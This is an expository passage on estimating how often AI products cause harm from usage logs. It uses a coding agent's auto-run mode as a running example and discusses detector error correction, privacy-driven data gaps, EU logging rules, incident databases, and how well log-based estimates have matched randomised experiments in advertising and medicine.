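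Companies increasingly use language models to detect harms, because a model can pick up meaning in transcripts that a keyword search would miss. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that uses a model to summarise conversations and then groups similar ones, so analysts can study usage without reading private chats. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

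In one test of Clio, people reviewed 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the model's summaries accurate. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, where they left out some requests. Summaries of long agent sessions might also leave out requests, and auto-run sessions may well be longer. In a separate test on synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% of ordinary ones and 84% of concerning ones to the right topic. Tamkin and colleagues think the lower figure is partly due to overlapping categories and to the poor quality of the test conversations, since the model that wrote them tended to avoid producing harmful material.

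The model also rated the 200 conversations for potential harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a high rank correlation with human ratings (0.84), but this measures only whether people and the model put conversations in a similar order. A model that scored every conversation one point too low could have a perfect rank correlation and still miss many harms above a fixed cut-off. Rank correlation therefore can't replace sensitivity and specificity in the formula.

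Tamkin and colleagues then used these ratings to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and programming questions related to security or networking. The programming questions matter most for a coding agent, because if people who do network administration prefer auto-run, the classifiers will raise more false alarms in that mode. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so they couldn't find mistakes that the model and the classifiers both made.

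Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, on a four-level scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This test is lenient because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the truth unless the truth was "severe", and each kind of severe disempowerment potential occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations. Their first stage, in which a smaller model discarded irrelevant conversations, kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe rating. If the main classifier also found 90% of such conversations among those it received, the overall sensitivity would be about 81%.

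Separate figures for each category are more useful. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a classifier to sort conversations into asking, doing and expressing. One of the researchers labelled 194 of them by hand without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier found 78% of the conversations the researcher had labelled "expressing" (its recall), but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there (its precision). It therefore put 0.78 / 0.35, or 2.2 times, as many conversations in the category as the researcher did. The study treats the resulting share as a noisy upper bound, but an upper bound for each of two groups wouldn't show which group had the higher rate.

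### Correcting the rates with hand-labelled sessions

If the analyst knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the observed rate can be turned around:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For auto-run, this gives (0.001735 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00092, the true rate of 9.2 per 10,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The analyst estimates the model's sensitivity (0.8 here) and specificity (0.999 here) by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of cases.

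The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected rate:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n sessions, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. People have labelled m₁ harmful sessions and m₀ harmless ones. Running the detector on more sessions shrinks only the first term, because the other two shrink only if people label more sessions.

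For rare harms, the middle term is the obstacle. If people label 10,000 harmless sessions, the detector will have wrongly flagged about ten of them on average, but the number could easily be five or fifteen by chance. This variation alone leaves a margin of about ±8 per 10,000 around a true rate of 9.2 per 10,000. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be adequate for a model's exam score, but it is far too wide to measure a harm that occurs in less than 0.1% of sessions.

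#### Reading what the detector flagged

Having people read every flagged session takes much less work. In the experiment with 100,000 sessions per mode, the detector flags about 174 auto-run sessions and 137 ask-first sessions. Reading those 311 transcripts would remove the false alarms and leave about 74 real losses in auto-run mode and 37 in ask-first mode, which again gives a ratio of 2.

The reviewers don't know how many losses the detector missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would hardly help, because 5,000 from each mode would contain only one or two missed losses between them. The company could instead have staff delete dummy files in test sessions in both modes and count how many of these planted losses the detector finds. With 100 planted losses in a mode, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. Planted losses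 might be easier to find than real ones, but a large gap between the modes would be a clear warning that the detector doesn't find real losses equally often in both.

#### Separate corrections for each group

The company could save work by estimating the detector's error rates once and using them for both modes. If the error rates are the same in both, the analyst can correct the observed risk difference by dividing it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. The false alarms cancel, so the analyst doesn't need a precise estimate of them. In the example, 3.675 / 0.799 gives the true difference of 4.6.

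*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong when the error rates differ. Two language models judged answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known correct answers. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large, one of the two judges, it was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's lead in biology, in percentage points, as estimated from Mistral Large's judgments.

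| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and still produced a confident estimate. With separate error rates, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the other cases. It got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size.

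The judge in this example was unusually poor, so the correction divided by a number close to 0, which magnifies any error. Dividing by 0.8 would magnify it by only a quarter. But in mathematics, where the judge was better and its error rates didn't clearly differ between the models, the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the two models were practically level. Fiedler therefore treats a difference in error rates as a warning sign, but doesn't assume that the shared correction is reliable when there is no clear difference.

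PPI++ is less affected by a poor judge because it then relies mostly on the human labels, but this reliance is a weakness when harms are rare. A sample of 10,000 auto-run sessions would contain only about nine losses, so the method would start from a very rough estimate.

The company should therefore check the detector separately in each mode. Ideally, the people labelling sessions shouldn't know which mode was used, since they might look harder for losses where they expect them. Hiding the mode is difficult because requests for approval appear throughout an ask-first transcript, but the company could remove them before review.

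No formula can correct the labels for losses that leave no trace in the transcript, because a person reading it will miss them just as the detector did. The measured sensitivity is therefore the share of *visible* losses that the detector finds. It could be 80% in both modes even if far more losses leave no trace in auto-run.

### Harms that never reach the log

Many consequences happen outside the product. An agent's faulty code may fail on a customer's computer a month later, or someone may follow a chatbot's advice and never mention the result. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't see whether a user came back later with regrets. Linking each user's conversations would help, as would support tickets and records of restored backups, if the company has them for both groups.

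Some misuse is visible only when accounts are compared. Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were coordinated abuse. An analysis that classifies sessions one by one would count them all as harmless.

Deleting transcripts can also affect the two groups differently. Suppose a company deletes transcripts after 30 days and then can't tell which mode a loss occurred in. If ask-first users notice 80% of their losses within 30 days and auto-run users, who watch less closely, notice 50%, the company can attribute 37 of the 46 ask-first losses and 46 of the 92 auto-run losses. The measured ratio of auto-run to ask-first losses falls from 2 to about 1.25. The company could avoid this by keeping a short record of each session's mode and date for longer than the transcript,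 which would intrude less on privacy than keeping every conversation.

Some sessions are missing from the data altogether because they took place in a private mode or under an account with special terms. Clio's analysis of general usage leaves out Team, Enterprise and zero-retention customers. It also discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, which protects privacy but could hide a rare harm. Anthropic doesn't apply that rule when it uses Clio for safety investigations.

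If people can choose a private mode for each conversation, they will probably use it for sensitive ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The company then introduces a private mode that isn't logged, and people use it for 5% of all conversations but 40% of the harmful ones. The log now contains 60 harmful conversations out of 95,000, so the observed rate falls from 10 to 6.3 per 10,000, even though there are still 100 harmful conversations in total. If the company released a new model in the same week, analysts might wrongly attribute the drop to the model.

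#### What European law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise (*Article 19*). Organisations that use the systems will have the same duty (*Article 26*). According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system after its release.

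These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union has postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data it needs to check their compliance.

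Six months is long enough for an analysis with a week's follow-up, but not for harms that take a year to appear. Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't require a company to record why a user chose a feature or whether anyone later came to harm. An ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these requirements wouldn't apply to it.

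### Why incident databases cannot supply the missing rate

Public databases of AI incidents include harms that happened outside the product, but they can't fill the gap because they don't record how much AI systems are used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling of reports in a year could mean that AI systems are failing more often, that people are using them twice as much, or that detection and reporting have improved.

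Even where the data for a denominator exist, the analyst has to choose which one to use. For AI in hospitals, Santoro suggests counting model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or patient visits involving AI. Each gives a different rate for the same harms. For a coding agent, the denominator could be commands, sessions or users, and a rate per command would hide any losses that auto-run causes by running more commands.

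*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared autonomous-vehicle cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, with California's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The state's record is better because companies testing autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Each month, the database had between zero and four incidents, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months in either direction didn't produce a statistically significant match.

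The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", as public health agencies do with epidemics. They did this once from the database and once from the state's reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance actually occurred:

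κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. According to the database, 54% of months fell in the phase for no known incidents, but none did according to the state's reports. The paper counts 85 months in a period of only 74, so its exact figures may need correcting, but correcting them probably wouldn't turn such a weak match into a close one.

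Abraham and colleagues think experts can get more from the database by reading the reports and using what they know about the industry. They identified Waymo's first reported incident in California, Cruise's expansion there and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023 this way. They had already examined the state's data, so this wasn't an independent test. These events also concern how many cars were on the road, so we can't tell from them whether each mile became safer.

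For most other AI harms, the denominator is much harder to find. Abraham and colleagues' study of deepfakes used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in place of the number of fakes. Popularity on GitHub measures programmers' interest in the tools, which may change for reasons unrelated to how many fakes people make.

An AI company can't reliably estimate how often harm occurs by dividing the incidents in a public database by its own session count. A reporter may find an agent that deleted files without asking more newsworthy than one whose user clicked "approve", so the published cases could exaggerate the danger of auto-run. The company can still use these cases to check its detector if it can match them to sessions in its log and count how many the detector flagged. A detector that missed several of them probably misses many less obvious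 losses too. Finding all of them would prove little, since the losses that reach the news tend to be the most obvious.

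## How closely log estimates match experiments

Researchers can check how well adjustment works by comparing an adjusted estimate from existing records with the result of a randomised experiment on the same question. They have done this most thoroughly in online advertising and medicine.

### Advertisements on Facebook

The closest parallel to AI usage logs comes from Facebook, where software decides who sees an advertisement and the company records what those people do next. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) examined 563 large advertising experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. Some experiments compared several versions of a campaign, so there were 663 pairs of test and control groups. These pairs gave 1,673 results when each outcome, such as a page view or a purchase, was counted separately.

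In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a control group, which never saw the ad, and a test group, which could. In the median experiment, 23% of the test group never saw the ad, perhaps because they stayed away from Facebook or other advertisers outbid this one. Random assignment gives a reliable estimate of the ad's effect on the people who saw it.

The researchers then ignored the control group, as if nobody had run an experiment. Within the test group, they compared people who saw the ad with people who didn't, and adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics. These included age, interests, recent activity on Facebook, earlier dealings with the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of how each person would respond to the ad. They made the adjustment in two ways. In one, they sorted people into 100 bands by propensity score and compared those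 who saw the ad with those who didn't within each band. In the other, they used double machine learning.

The table shows the median "lift", which is the number of extra responses the ad caused, as a percentage of the responses the same people would have made without it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
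| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually made the ads look far more effective than they were. Double machine learning did better, but its estimate still differed significantly from the experiment's in 75% of cases. It was closer to the experiment's result than the unadjusted comparison was in about four out of five cases, but it removed at least 80% of the error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome.

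Facebook couldn't fix this by shrinking every estimate by the same amount, because the errors varied so much. In one set of late outcomes, the median lift was 60% in the experiments and 63% with double machine learning, but the middle half of those adjusted estimates ran from about −1% to 182%.

People who visit Facebook often are more likely to see an ad, and they tend to be more active online and so more likely to buy things. Whether a visitor sees a particular ad depends on an auction, and Facebook didn't keep the details of each auction. Gordon and colleagues therefore think the problem lies more in the data than in the models. The errors were smaller for campaigns seeking new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but they were still large. Milli's study of Twitter had reached a similar conclusion.

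### Records of past behaviour

The estimates in a different Facebook study came much closer to its experimental results. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Friends often have the same interests, so they may share the same link without influencing each other.

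Facebook hid a friend's post containing a link in a small, randomly chosen fraction of cases. People shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw the post and 0.019% when Facebook hid it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The researchers then replaced the experiment's control group with ordinary users who hadn't seen a friend share the link.

Without adjustment, this comparison gave a ratio of 28.5, an overestimate of 320%. Adjusting for age and gender still left an error of 231%. Also adjusting for how often each person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months cut the error to 31%. With about 3,700 variables, most of them counts of links shared from other websites, the ratio was 7.4. That is less than 10% too high and statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's result.

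One variable accounted for most of the reduction in error because it came close to measuring the confounder, a person's interest in what the website publishes. For websites that few people had shared before, the variable contained little information, and every method left a large error.

The advertising results look much worse partly because the ads had small effects. If the true lift is 5% and the logs give 24%, the risk ratios are 1.05 and 1.24, so the log estimate is 18% too high. Eckles and Bakshy's best estimate was almost 10% too high, an error that would turn a 5% lift into about 15%. Adjusted logs may therefore be good enough to detect a feature that doubles the rate of harm, but not one that raises it by 5%.

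For the coding agent, the company would probably learn more from events that happen more often, such as undoing a command or restoring a file, than from whether a user has lost data before. Past data loss is the obvious equivalent of past sharing, but permanent losses are so rare that almost every user's count would be zero, as with the unpopular websites.

### Trials of medicines

Medical researchers have compared records with experiments in a more planned way. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang, Schneeweiss and their collaborators in the RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. To give the method a good chance, they chose trials for which the claims showed the treatment, the outcome and the main confounders, and covered enough patients. The team compared people starting one drug with people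 starting another, matching them on more than 100 characteristics. They registered each plan publicly before looking at the results, to avoid adjusting the method until it gave the known answer.

These six trials show how the comparisons turned out. A hazard ratio below 1 favours the drug under study.

| Trial | Condition | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted | Trial (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
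| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 (0.42–0.83) |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
| ONTARGET | High blood pressure | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) |

In LEADER, adjustment removed most of an exaggerated benefit. In HORIZON-PFT, adjustment revealed a benefit that did not appear in the unadjusted figures. In IMPACT, the trial and the claims data gave significant results in opposite directions.

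Across all trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, and the adjusted estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval in 66% of cases. These figures were 0.93 and 88% for the 16 trials that researchers could imitate closely with claims data, and 0.53 and 50% for the other 16. The researchers devised this split after the main analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figures. Close imitation doesn't guarantee the right answer, since ONTARGET was among the closely imitated trials.

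Even when the correlation is high, individual estimates can be wrong by enough to matter for a single decision. The average difference between the claims estimates and the trial results was only about 1%, but the range that should contain 95% of the differences ran from a trial result about a third lower than the claims estimate to one about 50% higher. Some of that spread is due to chance, which affects the trials too. The PRONOUNCE comparison counts as a success, but the trial's interval was so wide that any claims estimate between 0.59 and 2.79 would have counted.

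Agreement is weaker across a less selective set of trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 comparisons, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE, and found a correlation of 0.58 between the two sets of results. Among the 62 that imitated the trial more closely, the correlation was 0.83. The review excluded treatments that work by changing behaviour, which probably resemble AI features more than drugs do.

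Observational studies not designed to imitate a trial do worse still on individual questions. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which draws on 29 earlier reviews, found that observational estimates were typically only 8% lower than those from trials, but 43% of the comparisons showed what it classes as extreme differences. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the average, which doesn't help a company deciding about one feature.

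### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known disagreement between records and a trial concerns hormone therapy after menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts a 1998 pooled analysis of observational studies, in which women taking combined oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84). Four years later, the Women's Health Initiative trial, which had randomly assigned over 16,000 women to the hormones or a placebo, reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 for the same disease (1.02 to 1.63).

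*Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains why studies of women already on the hormones missed the increased risk of a heart attack. The therapy raises that risk in the first years of use, and most of these women had passed that period when the studies began to follow them.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed one of the original sources, the Nurses' Health Study, as a series of trials of starting the hormones. They counted heart disease from the start of each trial. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up.

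Both intervals include 1, so the reanalysis alone doesn't prove that the hormones cause heart disease. But the large apparent benefit disappeared, and the results resembled the trial's. Hernán and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining disagreement came from differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause.

Auto-run could produce the same pattern. Suppose people who switch it on lose data five times as often as ask-first users in their first month, while they learn what the agent will do, and at the same rate as ask-first users after that. A study of established users would find a ratio of 1, while one that followed new users would find a ratio of 5 over the first month and about 1.3 over the first year, if they used the agent equally often throughout. The first-month figure would matter most to someone about to switch it on.

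### What good agreement depends on

Comparisons tend to go wrong when one group did not get the treatment. Three of the diabetes trials in RCT-DUPLICATE used a placebo, which doctors don't prescribe in ordinary practice, so the researchers substituted patients starting a much cheaper type of drug. They expected differences in wealth to distort the results. All three trials found practically no effect on heart attacks and similar events, but in the insurance claims data, patients on the more expensive drug had 10% to 19% fewer of these events.

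Comparing two model versions in the same menu is more like comparing two active drugs, because everyone has to use one of them. Comparing auto-run with ask-first is closer to the placebo trials, because many ask-first users may never have considered changing the setting.

The records must also show why people had the feature. For that, an advertising platform would have to store the details of billions of auctions a day, and Gordon and colleagues doubt that any company could justify the cost. Athey and colleagues note that technology companies often don't log even the probability of showing the item they showed, because calculating it takes a lot of computation when there are many items to choose from. Recording the reasons may be easier for an AI company when its own software makes the choice. If a router sends a message to a larger model because of a single score, the company can store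 that score. But it can't record a user's private reasons, such as the wish for an emotional conversation that apparently led people to choose ChatGPT's voice mode.

Timing is the main strength of AI logs. They can record the second at which someone switches on auto-run, whereas insurance claims don't show drugs that patients receive in hospital. For three trials of drugs started in hospital, RCT-DUPLICATE could begin counting only after discharge, when the drugs had probably already begun to work. Wang and colleagues report that a later analysis found this problem helped explain why some results disagreed. A company would create a similar gap if it deleted the logs of each user's first weeks with auto-run.

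Measuring outcomes is a greater weakness of AI logs, because many harms leave little evidence in them, and that evidence may differ between modes. Facebook, by contrast, counted purchases the same way whether or not people had seen the ad, so poor measurement can't easily explain the errors in the advertising study. In medicine, Wang and colleagues found that estimates agreed less well with experiments when the records captured the outcome less accurately.

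Comparing the log with an experiment wouldn't expose that last problem if both used the same detector. If the true ratio were 2 but the detector found only half as large a share of the losses in auto-run as in ask-first, a perfectly adjusted log and a perfectly randomised experiment would both give a ratio of 1.

### When the two studies ask different questions

A log estimate can also differ from an experiment without either being biased. This probably happened with the IMPACT trial, where patients had to stop their usual treatment when they joined. Stopping may itself have caused flare-ups. Patients in ordinary care seldom stop so abruptly, so the claims data couldn't be used to estimate quite the same effect.

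In the running example, an experiment that assigned modes across all sessions would show 4.6 extra losses per 10,000, while a correct log analysis of the effect on the exposed would give 1.9. Anyone who expected the two to match might wrongly conclude that adjustment had failed.

The analyst can check this by reweighting the experiment's results to match the sessions that users put in auto-run. In the experiment, auto-run adds 1 loss per 10,000 low-stakes sessions and 10 per 10,000 high-stakes ones. Of the sessions that users put in auto-run, 90% were low-stakes, so the experiment implies an effect of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 losses per 10,000 sessions, which matches the log estimate. But reweighting works only for differences that both studies recorded. If the experiment enrolled only volunteers, they might have watched the agent more closely than other people doing the same work.

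The two Facebook studies avoid most of this ambiguity. Gordon and colleagues used the same people, ads and dates for the experimental and log estimates, and both estimates measured the effect on people who saw the ad. The errors in the log estimates are therefore much better evidence of confounding than a disagreement between a trial and a separate set of insurance records.

### The missing test for AI logs

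As of 2026, no published study appears to have checked an adjusted estimate of harm from AI usage logs against an experiment on the same feature. The ChatGPT voice research comes closest, but it compared an unadjusted difference in the logs with a trial of different people under different conditions. We therefore don't know whether estimates from AI logs would match experiments about as closely as those from the advertising data or those from the best of the medical records.

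Outsiders would struggle to check how closely log estimates match experiments because, as Athey and colleagues point out, academic researchers rarely get data from well-run experiments at technology companies. Gordon and Zettelmeyer had to become part-time Facebook employees, for three hours a week, to do their study. An earlier version of the study covered 850 experiments, but they had to drop some when they added double machine learning because Facebook no longer had the necessary data on individuals.

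A company could run the test itself with a design that Eckles and Bakshy describe, the doubly randomised preference trial. The company would randomly select which consenting users may choose their own mode, then randomly assign a mode to the rest. Both groups would use the same product in the same weeks, and the company would use the same detector to identify losses. The analyst would adjust the results from the users who chose for confounding, average them over the same mix of sessions, and compare them with the results from the randomly assigned users. A gap larger than chance could explain would suggest that the adjustment missed some confounding or that being allowed to choose had an effect.

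Earlier trials of this kind had only 445 and 202 participants, too few to show whether letting people choose had caused any bias. Studying rare harms would require far more. With 51,000 randomly assigned sessions in each mode, the experiment could detect that auto-run adds 4.6 losses per 10,000, but the margin of error would be about ±3.2. It therefore could not rule out an adjusted estimate of 7.5, which would be over 60% too high. Narrowing the margin to ±1 would take about 530,000 sessions in each mode, so the company might do better to start with a more common outcome, such as commands that users undo.
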